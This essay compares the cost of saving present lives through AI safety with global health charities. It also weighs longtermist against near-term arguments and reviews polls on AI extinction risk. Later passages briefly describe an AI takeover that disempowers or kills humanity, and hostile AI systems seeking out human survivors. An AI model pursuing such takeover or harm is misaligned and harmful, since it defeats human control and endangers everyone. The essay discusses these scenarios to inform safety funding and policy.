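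AI safety is the cheaper way to save present lives if cutting the risk by one percentage point costs less than $280 billion. The programme at the start of this section would cost $100 billion per point, and Lifland's estimate for AI is $30 billion, so both are below that threshold.

This comparison assumes that everyone would die immediately. Lifland's estimates, like many others, multiplied the risk over a whole century by the number of people alive today. But over a century nearly all of those people will be replaced by others who are not counted under this view, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose.

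A rough correction is to assume that the years people have left are spread evenly between 0 and 80, which gives the usual average of 40. If extinction came in 30 years, five-eighths of today's population would still be alive, with 25 years left on average. That is a loss of about 16 years for each person alive now. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets the minimum standard for its health grants at one year of healthy life for every $100. Treating all the years as healthy, a one-point cut in risk meets that standard if it costs no more than this:

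| When extinction would happen | Years lost per person alive today | Most that a one-point cut should cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 40 | $320 billion |
| In 10 years | 31 | $245 billion |
| In 30 years | 16 | $125 billion |
| In 50 years | 6 | $45 billion |
| Any time this century, all dates equally likely | 11 | $85 billion |

If the programme costs $100 billion per percentage point of risk reduced, it is worth funding if the danger is 10 or 30 years away, but not if the danger is spread evenly over the century. At Lifland's figure of $30 billion, it is worth funding in every row of the table.

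### A price limit mistaken for a result

Lifland's range for existential risk in general, $125 to $1,250 per present life saved, has a different problem because it rests on the target of a proposed fund. The fund would aim to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion it spent. Lifland divided those sums by the 800,000 present lives that such a cut would save.

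But nobody had shown that money could achieve this. The figure came originally from *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off…*, a forum post that asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay for a cut of that size, not how much it would cost. The proposed limit also came from people who valued the far future, so using it to test whether the far future matters was partly circular. And some of the projects they had in mind, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would not save most people alive today.

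Even in the original discussion, one participant was more interested in how the others got their numbers than in the numbers. How the number was reached is also a question for any estimate of AI safety's cost per life saved. GiveWell can count the nets its charities deliver and compare death rates in places with and without them, but donors to AI safety have no comparable evidence.

### What the next billion buys

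Todd's main objection was diminishing returns. He guessed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, and that cutting it by a second point might cost $100 billion or more. By his figures, the first cut would save present lives about 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's best charities, and the second at most about twice as cheaply. He also expected others to spend tens of billions of dollars on these risks, perhaps hundreds of billions, whatever any one donor did. A new gift would then fund only what that spending had left undone, and he thought it might do 10 to 100 times less good than the same amount given as part of the first billion.

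He suggested a simple rule, that each doubling of the budget removes about the same amount of risk. An extra dollar then does half as much good every time the budget doubles. The $1.8 billion that funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* expect to give in 2026 is at least 18 times Shulman and Thornley's old figure for yearly spending. If Lifland's $375 was right for the smaller budget, the rule gives

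$375 × 18 = $6,750 per present life.

Saving a life through global health has also become more expensive. According to Coefficient Giving, GiveWell lowered its minimum standard this year from eight times its benchmark to six, so the weakest grants it accepts now do three-quarters as much good per dollar. If saving a life cost $5,000 at the old minimum, it costs about $6,700 at the new one. The near-tie with AI safety is a coincidence, since every number in it is rough. But the calculation shows how growth in the budget alone could eliminate a 12-to-1 advantage.

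Budgets are still growing in both fields. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion this year. It is also giving $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, up from the $175 million it had planned. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, calls $40 billion a year in donations from new AI fortunes plausible but highly uncertain. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that rich people have usually given away 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, whereas the $40 billion figure is based on about 10%.

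*AI safety philanthropic capital* models a future in which donors want to spend $6.84 billion a year on AI safety but the field cannot use that much until 2033. At that level of spending, the doubling rule would put the cost of saving a present life at more than $25,000. But the rule may be too pessimistic. Researchers can now study far more capable systems than they could in 2022, and the danger may be closer, so a dollar could achieve more today than it would have then.

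A small donor also has to consider what larger donors will do in response. GiveWell gives the example of someone who donates $50 to a vitamin programme that GiveWell would have funded anyway. GiveWell then has $50 more for malaria nets, so the donor has in effect paid for nets. Similarly, a gift to a well-known AI safety group may only free a large funder's money for its next choice. A donor who knows of a good project that the large funders have missed can do much more good by funding it.

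### If AI arrives soon

In the table above, a one-point cut in risk is worth nearly three times as much to people alive today if the danger comes ten years from now rather than at any time this century. But a shorter timeline also leaves less time for research. Coefficient Giving says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

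One contributor to the discussion of *What does good look like for longtermism* argued that a near catastrophe makes global health a much worse buy. A life saved normally means about 40 more years. If everyone will be dead in five, it means only five more, so a health charity would have to save lives for £625 instead of £5,000 to do as much good. The arithmetic is right, but it requires extinction to be certain. With a 10% chance of extinction in five years, a life saved is still worth

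(0.9 × 40) + (0.1 × 5) = 36.5 years,

and the equivalent price rises only from £5,000 to about £5,500. Even people who are very worried about AI should therefore make only a small deduction.

A good outcome from AI could matter more. Coefficient Giving expects that safe, transformative AI would make the world much richer and reduce the need for health charity. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* goes further and assumes that, if such AI arrives, it would have saved any child a donor saves. That makes sense only for gifts made after the AI arrives, because a cure in 2030 can't help a child who dies of malaria in 2027. If the future is as good as accelerationists hope, keeping her alive to see it is worth more than usual, which is a reason to give to health charities now.

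### Careers

Unlike donating, working in AI safety earns a salary. A selfish person might reasonably take such a job because it is interesting and pays well, without expecting it to protect her. For an altruist, a career may now be worth more than a donation. In the 2021 discussion of prices, one participant believed longtermists had far more talent than money, but Coefficient Giving now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

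Published estimates of what one researcher achieves differ enormously. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, by a first-year student choosing a career, concludes that the work does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The student assumed a modest 0.75% chance of catastrophe, but also that each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, a figure suggested in a forum comment. The calculation counts 90 billion people, most not yet born. Counting only the eight billion alive today reduces the estimate to about $450,000 a year, still more than nearly any graduate could donate.

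*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, gives two estimates. The low one assumes that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%. Counting only people alive today, each researcher would save about one life per year of work, slightly less than a donation of £3,000 a year would. Even this may be too high, because it treats the 1% reduction as a full percentage point. If it means 1% of a 10% risk, each researcher would save a tenth of a life per year.

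The middle estimate is about 25,000 times higher, at one life for every five minutes of work. It includes people born later, but they account for less than a fifth of the years at stake. Nearly all of the gap comes from assuming that research works much better, fewer researchers share the credit, and they finish sooner. Two people who agree about the far future could therefore still differ by a factor of thousands in how many lives they expect to save by becoming AI safety researchers.

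Dividing a field's total impact by its number of researchers also overstates how much a new researcher adds. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* observed that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 people have. Suppose the first 500 have an 8% chance and all 1,000 have a 10% chance. The average contribution is then 0.01 percentage points per person, but the second 500 add only 0.004 each.

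Someone deciding between careers can compare the work with what she would otherwise give away. An engineer who donates $15,000 a year saves about three lives. To match that, a year of safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 3 in 8 billion. If 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and she makes an average contribution, the whole field would have to cut the risk by only

200,000 years of work × 3 ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075 percentage points.

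If someone 70% as good would otherwise have taken the job, the figure rises to 0.025 points, and it would be higher still if the person joined late or the danger were further off. That still seems achievable, provided the work does more good than harm. Some safety research makes AI products easier to sell, which may speed up their development. The April estimate's author expects some researchers to do more harm than good, but notes that people disagree about which ones.

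### Votes and campaigns

Supporting a tax takes the selfish person almost no effort if somebody asks her opinion. Going out to vote for it is less obviously worthwhile. Suppose that her vote has a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding whether the $10 billion programme goes ahead. The programme is worth $10,000 to her, so her vote is worth less than a fiftieth of a cent to her in added safety. But the same vote would save, in expectation, 0.13 lives of people alive today, so an altruist would have to give about $670 to a health charity to do as much good. Real elections involve many issues, and if her candidate is only 10 percentage points more likely than the other to adopt the programme, the equivalent gift falls to $67. That is still a good return on an hour's work.

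Donors can also pay for political campaigns. In the *Asterisk* discussion, Reich points out that governments have far more money than philanthropists, and argues that successful projects usually need public funding to grow. If a $1 million campaign made the $10 billion programme one percentage point more likely, it would bring in an expected $100 million of public money. Nobody knows whether campaigners could achieve that, and some of the money would come from other useful programmes. But a successful campaign would avoid the free-rider problem, because the law would require everyone to pay.

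## Finding the decisions that still depend on the far future

People who care about the far future and people who care only about those alive today often support the same projects. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander wrote that longtermists reach different conclusions from thoughtful short-termists "pretty rarely". As exceptions, he suggested that longtermists might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, because the gain compounds over centuries, or try to improve a civilisation's values gradually. But in 2022 he rarely saw them do either unless the work also had benefits sooner. Most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a century, and they were trying to influence which happened.

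William MacAskill called any such agreement fragile and thought it could easily end as more money reached the field or the evidence changed. He also worried that people who join because AI might kill them soon would have no reason to stay if AI progress slowed down, whereas a longtermist would look for the next most useful thing to do for the future.

The outlooks have already led to different conclusions about how fast to develop AI and, on some estimates, about whether to give to AI safety or to health charities. A simple way to find other cases is to rank two options with no weight on future people, then raise the weight and see whether the ranking changes. If it never changes, people can choose without first agreeing on how much future people matter. Otherwise, the weight at which it changes shows how much concern for the future is needed to change the decision.

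### A choice that reverses

Suppose that a government can afford only one of two programmes. Option A lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that kills 90% of people, after which the survivors rebuild. Option B lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. Among the eight billion people alive today, the expected number of lives saved is

Option A: 0.01 × 0.9 × 8 billion = 72 million

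Option B: 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million.

Option A is clearly better for people alive today. But preventing extinction also saves everyone who would have lived later, whereas humanity would survive the lesser disaster anyway. Option B becomes better once 0.5% of the future lives counted exceeds the 32 million difference, which takes more than 6.4 billion future lives.

| How future people count | Future lives counted | Lives saved by option A | Lives saved by option B |
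| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 0 | 72 million | 40 million |
| Discounted at 3.5% a year | 2.9 billion | 72 million | 54.5 million |
| Discounted at 1.5% a year | 6.7 billion | 72 million | 73.5 million |
| Fully, but each century has a one-in-six chance of extinction | 60 billion | 72 million | 340 million |
| Fully, with 100 trillion people to come | 100 trillion | 72 million | 500 billion |

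At 100 million births a year, 6.4 billion people will be born in the next 64 years, so a voter who cares about her grandchildren's generation as much as her own would choose option B without considering the far future. If 100 trillion people will be born in the future, option B is better even when a future life counts for about 1/15,000 as much as a present one. The choice therefore depends on the future but doesn't require strong longtermism.

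The row with 60 billion people addresses an objection from a commenter on Hutchinson's post about longtermists' priorities. Preventing extinction now has an enormous effect on the far future only if the danger later falls and stays low. Otherwise, the government has only delayed extinction. With a one-in-six risk every century, humanity would last six more centuries on average. That is a tiny fraction of the future longtermists hope for, but it still contains nine times as many people as option B needs.

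The assumption about recovery matters more. The table assumes that a world that has lost 90% of its people would recover with no further loss, but far fewer children would be born while the survivors rebuilt. If births ran at half their normal rate for 200 years, 10 billion people would never exist, and option B would need 26.4 billion future lives to be the better choice. The survivors might also fail to rebuild. If the chance of that were one half, option A would protect the far future as well as option B and save more present people, so it would be better however much weight future lives were given. A longtermist who picks option B is therefore relying on a forecast about recovery, for which there is hardly any precedent.

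### Near-extinction and extinction

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only present lives count, the difference between peace and the first war is 7.92 billion lives at today's population, and the difference between the two wars is another 80 million. Parfit expected most people to think the first difference was bigger, but he believed the second was very much bigger. His reason was that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and if the whole history it could have on a habitable Earth were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

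Parfit compared outcomes, but a government must also weigh probabilities, and the two outlooks can then disagree about which dangers to work on. Toby Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. So someone who counts deaths might treat nuclear war as half as great a danger as AI, while someone who counts only existential catastrophes would treat it as a hundredth as great. Shulman and Thornley infer that a strong longtermist government with a fixed budget would move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. The shift should be smaller than those ratios suggest, because a nuclear war could leave humanity less able to survive later dangers.

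### Refuges

A refuge is a well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call it a pure longtermist good, meaning that it does little for people alive today but improves humanity's long-term prospects.

An invented example shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose refuges for 10,000 people cost $1.65 billion a year, and the chance of a pandemic killing everyone outside them in the next ten years is 0.3%, a tenth of Ord's estimate for the century. Over those ten years, the refuges would save 30 lives in expectation for $16.5 billion, or $550 million each. That is nearly 40 times what the US Department of Transportation would pay to save a life.

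If the occupants had an even chance of rebuilding, the refuges would cut the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points. At the department's value of $14.2 million a life, they would be worth their cost if the government counted just 755,000 future people, fewer than are born in three days. Refuges therefore look like an excellent investment to nearly everyone except those who give future people no weight, to whom they look like a terrible one.

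Refuges would help less against hostile AI systems than against an engineered virus, even one that a terrorist made with an AI model's help, because hostile AI systems could look for survivors.

Shulman and Thornley think a democracy can pay for refuges without adopting longtermism. They suggest that officials count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend

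330 million × $5 = $1.65 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough for extensive refuges. It is about 4% of the yearly cost of their main package against catastrophes.

American officials have done something similar. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do, and noted that even a few pennies from each person would justify the cost. It also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape in prisons. In a case about environmental damage, a court faulted the Department of the Interior for ignoring the value people place on the existence of wilderness they may never visit.

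One objection is that people who care about others also care about what those others have to pay, so officials who count only the concern for others' benefits will approve too many projects. Shulman and Thornley accept this in general but point out that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build. Another objection is that charities should handle moral causes. Shulman and Thornley answer that many people will contribute only if everyone else does, and a government can arrange that.

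The $5 is only an illustration, however. An official would have to find out what people would actually pay, and check that those who offer $5 for refuges would not offer the same amount for any good cause a surveyor mentioned. But the proposal does let citizens, rather than philosophers, decide how much weight the far future gets.

### When concern for the future costs too much

Refuges are cheap, but a government convinced that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss would have reason to go much further. Shulman and Thornley suggest that it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never meet the outside world. It would raise taxes on consumption and cut spending on Social Security, much of medical care, parks and the arts. They say the longtermist argument goes too far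 because no democracy could sustain this.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, show how much depends on a number that nobody knows. In their illustration, the world divides its income between consumption and reducing existential risk, and each doubling of either budget does a fixed amount of good. It now spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of world GDP, on reducing the risk. Let *R* be how many times more good an extra dollar does there than it would in the hands of someone living on $500 a year. Their assumptions imply that at the best division of income,

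spending on risk ÷ spending on consumption = *R* ÷ 4,000.

The 4,000 comes from the cost of giving everyone $500 a year, which is 4% of world GDP, or 4,000 times current spending on reducing the risk. If *R* is 10, the world should spend about 0.25% of its income on reducing the risk. If *R* is 10,000, it should spend 71%, which leaves each person about $3,570 a year. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put *R* at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more.

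Even very high spending on protecting the future need not make life miserable. Greaves and Tarsney describe a world in which most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism and live on rice and beans, with little healthcare and no entertainment. They also describe a world in which specialised safety work soon runs out of good projects, and the best remaining way to protect the future is to have competent governments and a prosperous, educated population. Greaves and Tarsney find the bleak world somewhat less plausible, partly because people would burn out or rebel.

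Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would gain little from extreme spending, because a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. The best projects also save present lives cheaply, so the government would fund them first, and each project would leave less risk for the next to remove.

The rule that Greaves and Tarsney use, that every doubling of spending does the same good, doesn't support "almost as much". Raising spending from 0.001% of GDP to 0.25% takes about eight doublings, and raising it from 0.25% to 71% takes another eight, so a government that stops at 0.25% gets only half of the available reduction in risk. For Shulman and Thornley to be right, returns must fall faster than that. They may well, because the risk can't fall below zero and so the rule can't hold for very large budgets, but nobody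 has measured how fast returns fall.

Ord objects that longtermism doesn't have to overshoot. Most people believe that everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but few conclude that a government should ruin its own citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist can likewise believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit the sacrifices a state may demand. Moral uncertainty and respect for other people's views are further reasons to limit them. Ord's own proposals are moderate. He would raise the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of its income.

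Thornley replied that he and Shulman were criticising only the argument from the sheer number of future lives. He agreed that other longtermist arguments avoid the problem. But a government can't use those arguments to work out how much risk a project must remove for each $1 billion it costs.

Both have a point. Ord is right that someone can value future people without wanting to tax living people into poverty. But the limit on spending then comes from a view about what governments may do to people, and an official still needs a figure for how much to spend. The two figures are also further apart than they look, since 1% of US GDP is about $310 billion a year, nearly eight times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

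Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit themselves to the cost-benefit standard, plus whatever citizens will pay for altruistic reasons, and not to lobby privately for more once they have it. They compare this to Parfit's story in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he believes the hitchhiker will pay him afterwards. Similarly, voters may work with longtermists only if they trust them not to use power to impose sacrifices later. The commitment also rules out counting trillions of future people when working out the cost per life saved, and then telling a government that the result is good value by a standard designed for its living citizens.

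### Reasons that do not require adding up future lives

Many people find extinction especially bad without believing that every missing happy life is a loss. Such a person might count extinction as worse than the deaths alone by a fixed amount. In the choice between the two programmes, option B is better if that amount is equivalent to more than 6.4 billion deaths, that is, if extinction is more than 1.8 times as bad as the deaths alone. A fixed amount also limits how much a government should pay to prevent extinction. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone, preventing it is worth twice as much rather than 10,000 times as much.

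The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people alive now have a reason of their own to care whether humanity survives. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. In another example, everyone becomes infertile and humanity slowly dies out. Nobody's life is cut short in either case, yet he thinks people would lose heart. A scientist might see little point in looking for a cancer cure that will take 50 years, and many other activities would also seem less worthwhile. If he is right, our own lives go well partly because we expect other people to live after us.

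This suits the near-term case, because the loss falls on the living. But it applies best to a slow or predictable extinction. If AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to lose heart. The scientist's project would still fail, whereas a survivor of a lesser disaster might finish it. But it is unclear whether that failure is a loss to the scientist once she is dead. Parfit discusses the painter Turner, who wanted his pictures to hang together in their own gallery. It is hard to believe that people harm Turner by refusing to build the gallery more than a century later. But Parfit also suggests that Turner need not have been irrational to make sacrifices for it. People can likewise care whether humanity continues even if its end would do them no further harm.

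Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with that kind of value is to sustain it. On his account, a person can want humanity to last without thinking that a larger population is better, just as people who love a language want it to survive without thinking that the world should contain as many speakers as possible. He doesn't say how many present lives humanity's survival is worth, which is the figure Thornley wants.

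Ord adds reasons based on the past. About 10,000 generations have handed down what they built and learned, and he suggests we owe it to them not to be the generation that breaks the chain. He also thinks a civilisation, like a person, can have virtues and vices. Like a reckless teenager, humanity gains dangerous powers faster than it gains the prudence and patience to handle them. Ord is willing to call someone a longtermist even if only a debt to the past moves them. He uses the word much more broadly than Shulman and Thornley had in mind, which explains some of their disagreement.

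Parfit thought that people who care little about the sum of happiness could still share his view of extinction, because extinction would end progress in science, the arts and justice when the greatest achievements were still to come. But if the highest achievements matter most and lie centuries ahead, this reason too might seem to justify almost any sacrifice now.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns doubts that most of these reasons can make it wrong to cause extinction. She is a contractualist, who holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On her view, people who never exist have no complaint, and the loss of civilisation isn't in itself a complaint on anyone's behalf. The remaining reasons are the pain and early death of existing people, and their distress at knowing that humanity is ending. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody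 minded, she would find nothing wrong with the extinction that followed. Other philosophers reply that contractualism itself is compatible with possible people having a claim to exist.

On her view, anyone who recklessly builds an AI that kills people still acts wrongly, so the view is compatible with a strong case for AI safety. But extinction is no longer an extra harm, which removes most of the case for refuges.

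It also matters what "humanity" means, because AI systems that killed everyone might still continue our science and art, which are part of what Parfit thought some people value most. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways without agreeing on one.

Anyone who accepts one of these reasons should also be willing to wait longer for superintelligence. Suppose the risk starts at 10%. Someone who values humanity's survival as highly as all the long lives that present people might gain should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by about 0.35 percentage points, which is half the reduction needed to justify the delay if only present people's interests count.

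### Power that nobody can take back

The outlooks can also disagree about futures in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises a rule of thumb from Nick Bostrom, that people acting for the good of all should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In one of its examples, small terrorist groups can make a biological weapon that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also be more authoritarian, and would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the future is worth 100 without such a government, the expected values are

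No world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

World government: 1 × 95 = 95.

Bostrom's rule favours the world government, although it is the worse choice.

Longtermists and people who care only about the living should both refuse this deal if present citizens would also lose 5% of the value of their lives, because that loss is worse than a 1% chance of death. They should disagree if the first rulers are mild and later ones are not. Suppose people alive today would lose only 0.5%, and later generations 5%. A government that counted only the living should then accept the deal, and a longtermist should reject it.

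Bostrom's rule works well if nearly every possible future is either superb or almost worthless, so that avoiding catastrophe is all that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect many futures in between. A permanent dictator might want almost anything, good or bad. If several groups divided up the resources of space, some might use their shares well and others badly.

For any of this to matter in a million years, something has to stop later generations from undoing it. Advanced AI might make that possible. A government could have AI systems enforce a constitution, and keep their goals from drifting by storing copies in many places and checking each one against the original. Distant star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them. A dictator could start without such tools, hold power for ten years, use it to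 stay for another twenty, and by then have AI that made his rule permanent.

Hutchinson thinks several developments have led longtermists to pay more attention to this danger. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people had expected, which makes them less likely to pursue completely alien goals. AI has also improved slowly enough for ambitious people to see that controlling it would be useful, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. She also considers the US government less respectful of the separation of powers than she would have hoped at such a moment.

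She isn't sure the shift is justified, because the effects of most actions fade within years and new technology has often undermined the powerful. She also suspects the shift happened partly for a social reason: more people find a power grab believable than extinction, so it is easier to unite people around preventing one. Greaves and Tarsney have similar doubts about attempts to improve values and institutions. Talented people have pushed them in competing directions for thousands of years, and improvements, unlike extinction, have no obvious mechanism to make them last.

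MacAskill disagrees. In a reply to Hutchinson, he gave a less than 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance to an event that meaningfully changes how good that long future is, though he accepted that fewer such events would have predictable effects. He had also surveyed people at a February 2026 meeting on existential security. The 16 who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, ahead of misaligned AI, and put biological risk fifth, though he warned that they were probably not representative. Still, Alexander's observation that longtermists rarely work on such problems seems out of date. MacAskill guessed, however, that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as these problems do.

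Participants in the same exchange also disagreed about AI takeover itself. MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, there is a better than even chance, perhaps 80%, that the human species lasts beyond 2100. Present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so even AI systems that cared very slightly about people would need to give up very little to keep some alive. The species could survive even if most people died. Another participant thought a death toll below 5% or above 95% was more plausible than one near a third.

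If one AI takeover in five killed everyone and the other four killed hardly anyone, expected deaths would be about a fifth of what they would be if every takeover killed everyone. Someone who counts only present lives should then pay about a fifth as much to prevent a takeover, unless she also counts living under AI rule as a harm. MacAskill's reason to prevent it would hardly change, because he sees AI safety as a question of who guides the future. Other longtermists might care less than either of them, even about a takeover that killed every human, which someone who counts only present lives would consider the worst outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that people who think the effects of everything except the end of civilisation fade over time would have little reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed every human would still carry civilisation on.

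Some measures against permanent concentrations of power would require very little sacrifice from people alive today. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties on space and on the rights of digital beings should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban claims to resources beyond the Earth. Someone who cares only about the living has no strong reason to object to either measure. They might well object to the paper's suggestion to delay advanced AI so that people have longer to deliberate, because some people alive today would die waiting for cures that the AI might bring.

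## Choosing reasons that move people

Scott Alexander recommended the near-term case partly because he expected it to persuade more people than talk of the year 30,000. Psychologists and pollsters have since collected evidence on this, but it is easy to misread because "persuading" somebody can mean at least four things. A person might accept the argument that AI could kill her and many others, tell a pollster that governments should do something about it, rank the risk above inflation or healthcare, or act, for example by signing a petition. Many people take only some of these steps, so a high rate of agreement is a poor guide to how many will act.

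### How bad people think extinction is

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to rank three outcomes adapted from Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. They counted people who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

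Some participants saw altered versions. One included a reminder that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In another, people would eventually live without war, crime or depression if humanity survived. Others replaced the deaths with sterility, or the people with zebras, to make the immediate suffering less vivid. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers 71 people, recruited mainly through effective altruist channels, who considered existential risk the most important cause.

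| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Superb future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people answer the original version as they would if they were counting present deaths. At today's population, the first difference is 6.4 billion lives and the second is 1.6 billion. So most people already count the way the near-term case requires. But a reminder a few sentences long roughly doubled the share who gave the longtermist answer, which suggests that the far future is easier to explain than Alexander thought. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the research, Schubert concluded that the public's views "may be relatively unstable".

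People also seem to accept most of the near-term argument already. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people about extinction from any cause. The median American put the chance within 100 years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Both estimates are much higher than the superforecasters', so few of these people need convincing that the danger is more than negligible. Of the Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

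Participants' reasons for thinking extinction would be bad fit the near-term case less well. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. Only the last is about people alive today. A campaigner who talks only about the listener's own death therefore leaves out reasons many listeners already have.

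### Agreeing with one sentence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement includes no reason why extinction would be bad, both a longtermist and somebody who cares only about her own children could sign it.

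Pollsters have since asked several groups whether they agree with that sentence. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites 70% agreement among 1,001 American voters in July 2023, but about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At the Harvard event in March 2026, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards.

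The people at that event had chosen to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections and questions for about 50. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most, and 9 of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

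An hour of discussion can evidently change what interested newcomers believe. But Soares and the moderator wrote the study, it had no comparison group, and the audience answered straight after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody checked what they believed or did a month later.

Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed with the statement, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with other disasters. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", though such a person might still support safety rules for AI. The near-term case answers the "not yet" objection well, because AI has improved enormously since the 2023 survey and many forecasters expect much more powerful systems within the respondents'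 lifetimes. It offers no ready answer to people who worry more about climate change.

More recent polls find widespread concern, but the figures depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with just over half of them "very" concerned. The same month, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Headlines reported the combined 63%, but the total is 37% without the moderate group.

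Answers about policy depend just as much on the options offered. When Public First asked whether to pause AI development or continue, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Measures that sound less drastic get more support. For example, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

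Polls conflict on whether conservatives or liberals worry more about AI. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that around the start of March 2026, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was 58% among Republicans and 63% among very conservative voters. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Conservatives may fear losing control more than they fear extinction, or opinion may have shifted between March and September.

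### Making people choose

When a survey asks about only one danger, people can call it important without giving anything up. Coleman and colleagues asked their 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, and 63% agreed. When they then asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

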